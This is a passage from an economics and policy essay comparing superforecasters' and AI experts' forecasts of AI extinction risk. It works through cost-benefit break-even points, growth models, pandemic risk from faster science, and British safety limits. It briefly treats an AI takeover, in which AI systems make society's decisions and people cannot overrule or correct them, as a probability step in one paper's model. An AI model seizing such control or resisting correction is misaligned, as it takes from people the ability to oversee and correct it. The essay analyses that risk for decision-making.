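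They cite the range of answers in the tournament as evidence. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, and a quarter gave figures too close to zero to read on a chart. Under Hadshar's assumptions, a 1% reduction in the risk is worth $7 billion if the risk is 0.25% and more than $330 billion if it is 12%, which is a wide range for a finance minister deciding how much to spend.

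Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this because even a 1% risk to billions of people would justify drastic action, including a halt to AI development. They think a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of an estimate it cannot explain to them. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, replies that nobody can avoid making forecasts. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect restrictions on AI to increase the risk, which is also a forecast, though without a number. She also gives an example in which numbers helped. In the winter of 2021–22, news reports conflicted on whether Russia would invade Ukraine, while the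 combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, before Russia invaded on February 24.

The example shows that forecasts can be useful for an event with few close precedents. It is weaker evidence that extinction forecasts are useful, because the Ukraine forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and find out within weeks whether they were right.

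I think a better reply is that doubt about a number is not a reason to replace it with zero. Suppose an official gives the AI experts' 3% only a one in ten chance of being right. Even if the risk is otherwise zero, the official should act on a risk of 0.3%, and a 1% reduction in that risk is still worth about $8 billion. The one in ten is itself a guess, as Narayanan and Kapoor could object, but the official has to choose a budget, and spending nothing also relies on a guess that the risk is too small or too hard to reduce to be worth any money.

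A reader made a similar point in a comment on their essay, asking why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. I think the objection is strongest against bans and weakest against research. A ban on some kind of AI imposes large costs on people who may never have been in danger. A government that funds research into making AI systems do what their users intend loses much less if the risk turns out to be tiny, and the research may lead to better products. Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument for their pandemic measures, which they think would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19, even if a worse one never comes.

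### Is 0.38% too small to matter?

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, which holds that even the slightest chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite. Reasoning is flawed if it can justify any expense by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

Hadshar's calculation values lives at an ordinary government price and leaves out everyone who would never be born. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is 1 in 263, which isn't minute. Shulman and Thornley cite figures showing that about 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, which adds up to a risk of about 1% per person over 78 years. The median superforecaster therefore put an American's risk of dying in an AI-caused extinction over that period at about two-fifths of the risk of dying on the roads, which few people think governments should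 ignore.

Governments also spend on much less likely disasters. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids at 0.0043%, about a ninetieth of their figure for AI. By Hadshar's method, removing 1% of that natural risk would be worth $120 million in total. NASA spent $150 million on tracking near-Earth objects in 2019 alone. The tracking may well be worth the money, since it could remove far more than 1% of the risk, and asteroids too small to cause extinction are dangerous too.

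A road safety programme that lowers every American's risk of death by 1 in 276,000 will save about 1,400 people, and statisticians can check afterwards that it did. An AI programme that lowers the chance of extinction by the same amount also saves 1,400 Americans on average, but it has a 1 in 276,000 chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves nobody. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, the two programmes are equally good. A taxpayer could still prefer to fund the road safety programme without making an arithmetic mistake, and would have the same preference whether the risk of extinction were 0.38% or 3%.

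## Which decisions depend on which group is right?

Using the AI experts' estimate of 3% instead of the superforecasters' 0.38% changes a decision only if the break-even probability, the level of risk at which acting and not acting are equally good, lies between the two. If both estimates are on the same side of it, a superforecaster and an AI expert who care about the same things should make the same choice.

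### The range of disagreement

Suppose an insurance policy pays £1,000 if an airline loses a traveller's bag. A traveller who puts the chance of that at 3% expects an average payout of £30, and one who puts it at 0.38% expects £3.80. If they care only about the average, both will buy the policy for £2 and neither will buy it for £50. At £20, only the first will buy it, because the break-even probability is the price divided by the payout, or 2%.

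The same reasoning works for a project that removes some share of the risk of extinction:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss from extinction)

The project is worthwhile on the AI experts' figure but not on the superforecasters' if:

0.0038 × share × loss < cost < 0.03 × share × loss

The top of this range is always 7.9 times the bottom, however effective the project is and however much people value survival, because both ends are multiplied by the same share and the same loss. At the US government's usual price for a life, the range for a project that removes 1% of the risk is about $10.5 billion to $83 billion.

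The share of projects the groups would disagree about depends on how widely the projects' costs vary. If costs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $1 billion to $1 trillion, the groups would disagree about 30% of the projects. If the range started at $1 million instead, they would disagree about 15%.

### Building advanced AI or stopping

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) treats the decision whether to build advanced AI at all as a gamble. People can carry on as now, with consumption growing by 2% a year, or they can adopt an AI that raises growth to 10% but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. Jones calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

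The cut-off depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

Take a γ of 2. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. With today's consumption set at 1, yearly wellbeing is then 7 − 1 ÷ consumption, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. Adding up all future years, and discounting later ones by 2% a year, gives these totals:

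Without the AI: 325

With the AI, if it does not kill everyone: 341.7

Cut-off: 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 = 4.9%

Jones repeats the calculation for an AI that immediately makes people infinitely rich, for one that also halves the ordinary death rate, and for a society that puts more weight on the future.

| What the AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
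| Infinite income | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite income, more weight on the future | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite income and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |
| Infinite income and half the death rate, more weight on the future | 99% | 91% | 91% |

All 18 cut-offs are above 0.38%, and 15 are also above 3%. The groups would disagree only in the other three cases, where γ is 3 and the AI does not lengthen lives. Longer lives raise the cut-off so much because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra income does. In Jones's model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

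Whether two forecasts lead to different decisions depends less on how far apart they are than on whether the break-even risk lies between them. In a simpler model, Jones assumes that the danger continues for as long as people use the AI. With a γ of 1 and a risk of 1% a year, they should use it for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. Doubling the risk to 2% a year means they should never start, because the break-even risk for starting is about 1.7% a year. The tournament's medians, converted to yearly risks, differ by a factor of eight, but both are far below 1.7%.

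Jones's cut-offs are for the risk if people adopt the AI, so the survey medians that assume AGI by 2070 (1% and 6% for extinction by 2100) are a closer match than the headline figures, despite the survey's weaknesses. With those medians, the groups also disagree about the first case with a γ of 2, because the cut-off of 4.9% falls between the two medians. Both groups would refuse the gamble where the cut-off is 0.9%.

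Jones also notes that it may be best to wait until the AI is safer, though the model doesn't include that option. In a rough extension of the calculation for 10% growth and a γ of 2, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it removes at least about half of the risk on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, or about a twentieth on the experts' estimate of 3%. By this calculation, both groups would rather build the AI than give it up for ever, but only the experts would favour a one-year pause that removed a fifth of the risk.

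The cut-off also depends on how much a person already consumes. With a γ of 2 and infinite income on offer, it is 7.1% for someone with average US consumption, 14% for someone who consumes half as much, and 1.8% for someone who consumes four times as much and so has less to gain. Only the last of these falls between the two groups' medians, so only the richest of the three would need to know which group is right. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. For anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that, the cut-offs would be lower, and some would fall between the two medians.

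### A larger risk behind the 0.38%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about an AI takeover, in which AI systems make society's main decisions and people can no longer overrule them. In their central case, a takeover raises growth to 30% a year, γ is 1.5, and people discount the future by 3% a year. The cut-off for immediate extinction is then 0.28%, below both medians, but it rises to 45%, far above both, if γ is 1. One passage misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%.

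They repeat this for many combinations of growth, discounting and γ, and none of the resulting cut-offs lies between 0.38% and 3%. Every cut-off is 0.30% or lower when γ is 1.5 or 2, and above 5% when γ is 1 or 0.7. Taken at face value, their results imply that the decision depends on γ and not on which group is right.

The very low cut-offs are hard to accept, though. The paper's formulas produce them only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. Jones uses $40,000 a year for American consumption, which would put that minimum at less than a dollar a year. A minimum that low also makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption in the central case, compared with six in Jones's model. Raising the minimum until a year of life is worth six years of consumption lifts the central cut-off from 0.28% to about 16%.

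Growiec and Prettner's more useful contribution is to split a forecast of extinction into steps. They multiply the probabilities that AI able to do all human work arrives, that it takes over, and that its goals then turn out to be fatal for humanity, either from the start or later because nobody can correct them. One of their scenarios matches the superforecasters' median:

0.2 × 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.0038, or 0.38%

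In this scenario, a takeover has a 2% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 19% chance of ending in catastrophe. Someone deciding whether to allow a takeover should use the 19%. Growiec and Prettner chose these numbers themselves and warn readers not to attribute them to the forecasters, who never gave separate estimates for the steps.

The split could even reverse the order of the two groups, and the two medians alone cannot rule this out. Suppose the superforecasters gave a takeover a 2% chance and the AI experts gave it a 30% chance. The experts' 3% would then imply a 10% risk of extinction if a takeover happened, about half of the superforecasters' 19%. With a cut-off of 15%, the experts would allow the takeover and the superforecasters would forbid it.

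### Speeding up science

The tournament has also informed a decision about engineered pandemics rather than AI, and there the answer does depend on which group is right. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether speeding up science is good. Faster science makes people healthier and richer sooner, but it may also bring forward the day when small groups can design deadly viruses. Clancy compares a world where science continues as usual with one where it stops for a year.

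If the only harm from faster science is that pandemics kill some people, its benefits outweigh that harm under both groups' forecasts. The break-even point is an increase of about 0.13 percentage points in everyone's yearly risk of death. Clancy derives an increase of 0.0021 points from the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.0385 points, 18 times as much, from those of the biological risk experts.

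The choice of group matters for decisions that depend on the risk of extinction. Clancy estimates that, once the dangerous period begins, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of 0.00016% (1 in 625,000). The experts' forecasts imply 0.02286% (1 in 4,375), about 140 times as high.

Most of that factor was already in the tournament's results, where the median forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among experts, a hundredfold gap. Clancy then allows for the chance that something else, such as very advanced AI, transforms or destroys the world first. A forecaster who expects this may give pandemics a low probability by 2100 only because there would be less time for one to happen. The experts thought such a change more likely, so the correction raises their forecasts more. For a pandemic that kills over 1% of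 people by 2100, it raises the experts' median from 10.25% to 14.62% and the superforecasters' from 4% to 4.16%. The same correction would widen the hundredfold gap on extinction to about 137-fold.

The hundredfold gap combines disagreements about how likely an engineered pandemic is and how likely one is to cause extinction. After the correction, the experts' yearly risk of an engineered pandemic between 2030 and 2050 is 0.41%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.06%. Comparing these rates with Clancy's extinction risks implies that roughly 6% of such pandemics would end in extinction on the experts' forecasts and 0.3% on the superforecasters'. That is a further factor of about 20, which makes the combined gap about 140-fold. The experts' 6% is fragile, because their median for extinction comes from seven people.

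Whether these risks justify slower science depends on how much would be lost if humanity died out. Clancy measures the value of the long-run future in years of eight billion people living as well as they do now. The table shows how valuable the future would have to be for slowing science to become the better choice, under two models of how science affects health.

| Forecasts used | Simple health model | More realistic health model |
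|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 90,964 years | 18,967 years |
| Biological risk experts | 472 years | 95 years |

Someone who values the future at 50 such years should favour faster science whichever group is right, and someone who values it at 100,000 should favour slower science. At 1,000 years, the choice depends on which group is right. The two groups' break-even values differ by a factor of about 200, rather than 140, because the higher death rate in the experts' forecasts also reduces the benefits of science.

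In the more realistic model, the break-even values correspond to discounting future wellbeing by 0.05% a year for the superforecasters and 1.4% for the experts. Clancy cites two common rates that fall between these, 0.2% from earlier work on the benefits of research and 1.1% from US government guidance issued in 2023. A person who used either rate would want faster science if the superforecasters are right and slower science if the experts are right.

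Clancy gives the superforecasters a three in four chance of being right. Averaging the two groups' estimates of extinction risk with those weights gives 0.0058% a year, which is 36 times the superforecasters' estimate and a quarter of the experts'. Even a reader who mostly trusts the superforecasters therefore has reason to take the experts' forecast seriously.

Clancy has other reasons to favour faster science. The dangerous discoveries may already have been made, in which case slowing down would not help, and faster science might find defences sooner. If each of these possibilities has an even chance of being true, there is about a 6% probability that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. Clancy acknowledges that the losses in that case could still outweigh the gains in the other 94%. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risks as separate goals.

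### Safety limits

Regulators sometimes set a limit above which they reject a risk whatever its benefits. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees industrial dangers in Great Britain, sorts risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) classes a risk of death below 1 in 1 million a year as broadly acceptable. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, barring exceptional reasons. Risks between these limits are tolerable if operators keep them as low as is reasonably practicable.

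If the risk is the same every year until 2100, the superforecasters' forecast implies a yearly risk of 1 in 20,500, about half the yearly limit of 1 in 10,000. The AI experts' forecast implies a yearly risk of 1 in 2,560, about four times the limit. Over 78 years, the limit amounts to a risk of 0.78%, which is the break-even probability for this decision.

Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, operators must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. If the risk falls in the middle band, below the intolerable limit, they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The document mentions a suggestion that operators close to the limit might have to pay up to ten times what the benefit is worth. If a regulator applied these rules to AI and accepted the superforecasters'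 estimate, it would allow the technology but could still demand expensive precautions.

The assumption of a constant risk hides a difference between the years before and after 2030. The medians for each date imply these average yearly risks:

| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,850 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

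Until 2030, both groups' figures are within the limit, and the superforecasters' figure is low enough to be broadly acceptable. After 2030, the two figures are on opposite sides of the limit.

HSE describes its limits as guidelines and says that they "rarely bite", because public concern usually leads to stricter control first. It has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. At a major industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The guidance for inspectors extends this limit to larger accidents by lowering it in proportion to the number of deaths. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be 1 in 800 billion a year. The superforecasters' figure is about 40 million times that, and the experts' is about 300 million times.

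HSE cautions that the criterion may not suit even burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, so applying it to human extinction is only an illustration. But the type of limit matters a lot, because the two groups' estimates fall on opposite sides of a limit on each person's risk, while both are far above a limit that tightens in proportion to the number of deaths.

### The value of finding out

When the break-even risk lies between the two estimates, it may be worth paying to learn more before choosing. Suppose an official gives each group an even chance of being right and is considering a measure that removes 1% of the risk. The measure is worth $10.5 billion if the superforecasters are right and $83 billion if the AI experts are, so on average it is worth about $47 billion, the same as if the risk were the compromise figure of 1.69%.

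If the measure costs $40 billion, an official who acts on the compromise will fund it. That wastes $29.5 billion if the superforecasters are right. Learning the truth first would avoid the waste in half of the cases, so it is worth up to $14.75 billion. The same calculation for other costs gives:

| Cost of the measure | Choice on the compromise figure | Value of learning which group is right |
|---|---|---|
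| $5 billion | Fund it | Nothing |
| $20 billion | Fund it | $4.75 billion |
| $40 billion | Fund it | $14.75 billion |
| $60 billion | Reject it | $11.5 billion |
| $100 billion | Reject it | Nothing |

Most evidence would fall well short of showing which group is right. If the measure costs $40 billion, the official should fund it as long as the experts have at least a 41% chance of being right. A study that will move this chance from 50% to either 45% or 55% is worth nothing, because the official will fund the measure either way. A study that will move it to either 40% or 60% can change the decision, but is worth only $0.25 billion.

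McCaslin and colleagues measured how far the answers to the 75 questions from their interviews would move people's forecasts. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how they would change their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 if it did or did not happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", which is high if the answer is likely to change a forecast by a lot.

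For example, a forecaster at 0.38% might give an event a 10% chance of happening and expect to raise the forecast to 2% if it does. To be consistent, the forecaster must lower it to 0.2% if the event doesn't happen, because the probability-weighted average of the possible later forecasts has to equal the present one. An event that would change the forecast even more is not informative if it almost certainly won't happen.

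The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.34% of the maximum possible value. The second most informative, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would seriously restrict many people's lives in some country by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. The best of ten of the most popular AI questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

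These scores measure changes in belief, which do not always change decisions. The forecaster in the example would cross a cut-off of 1.9%, like the one in Jones's first case with a γ of 3, but not a cut-off of 4.9%. The two groups may also find different questions most informative. Superforecasters put more weight on concrete harms from AI, while experts also cared about whether developers had given AI systems the right goals. This is weak evidence because the samples were small, and all the experts were worried about AI while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical.

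Whether to wait for an answer also depends on how long it would take. Suppose that in 2022 the official could have waited to learn which group was right, and that the measure does nothing until someone funds it. On the AI experts' forecasts, less than 1% of the risk to 2100 falls before 2030, so waiting until then would have been much better than spending $40 billion at once based on the compromise figure. But about 37% of the risk falls before 2050, so waiting that long would have lost about $30 billion of the measure's value if the experts were right. On average, the official would have done slightly better to fund the measure in 2022 without knowing which group was right.
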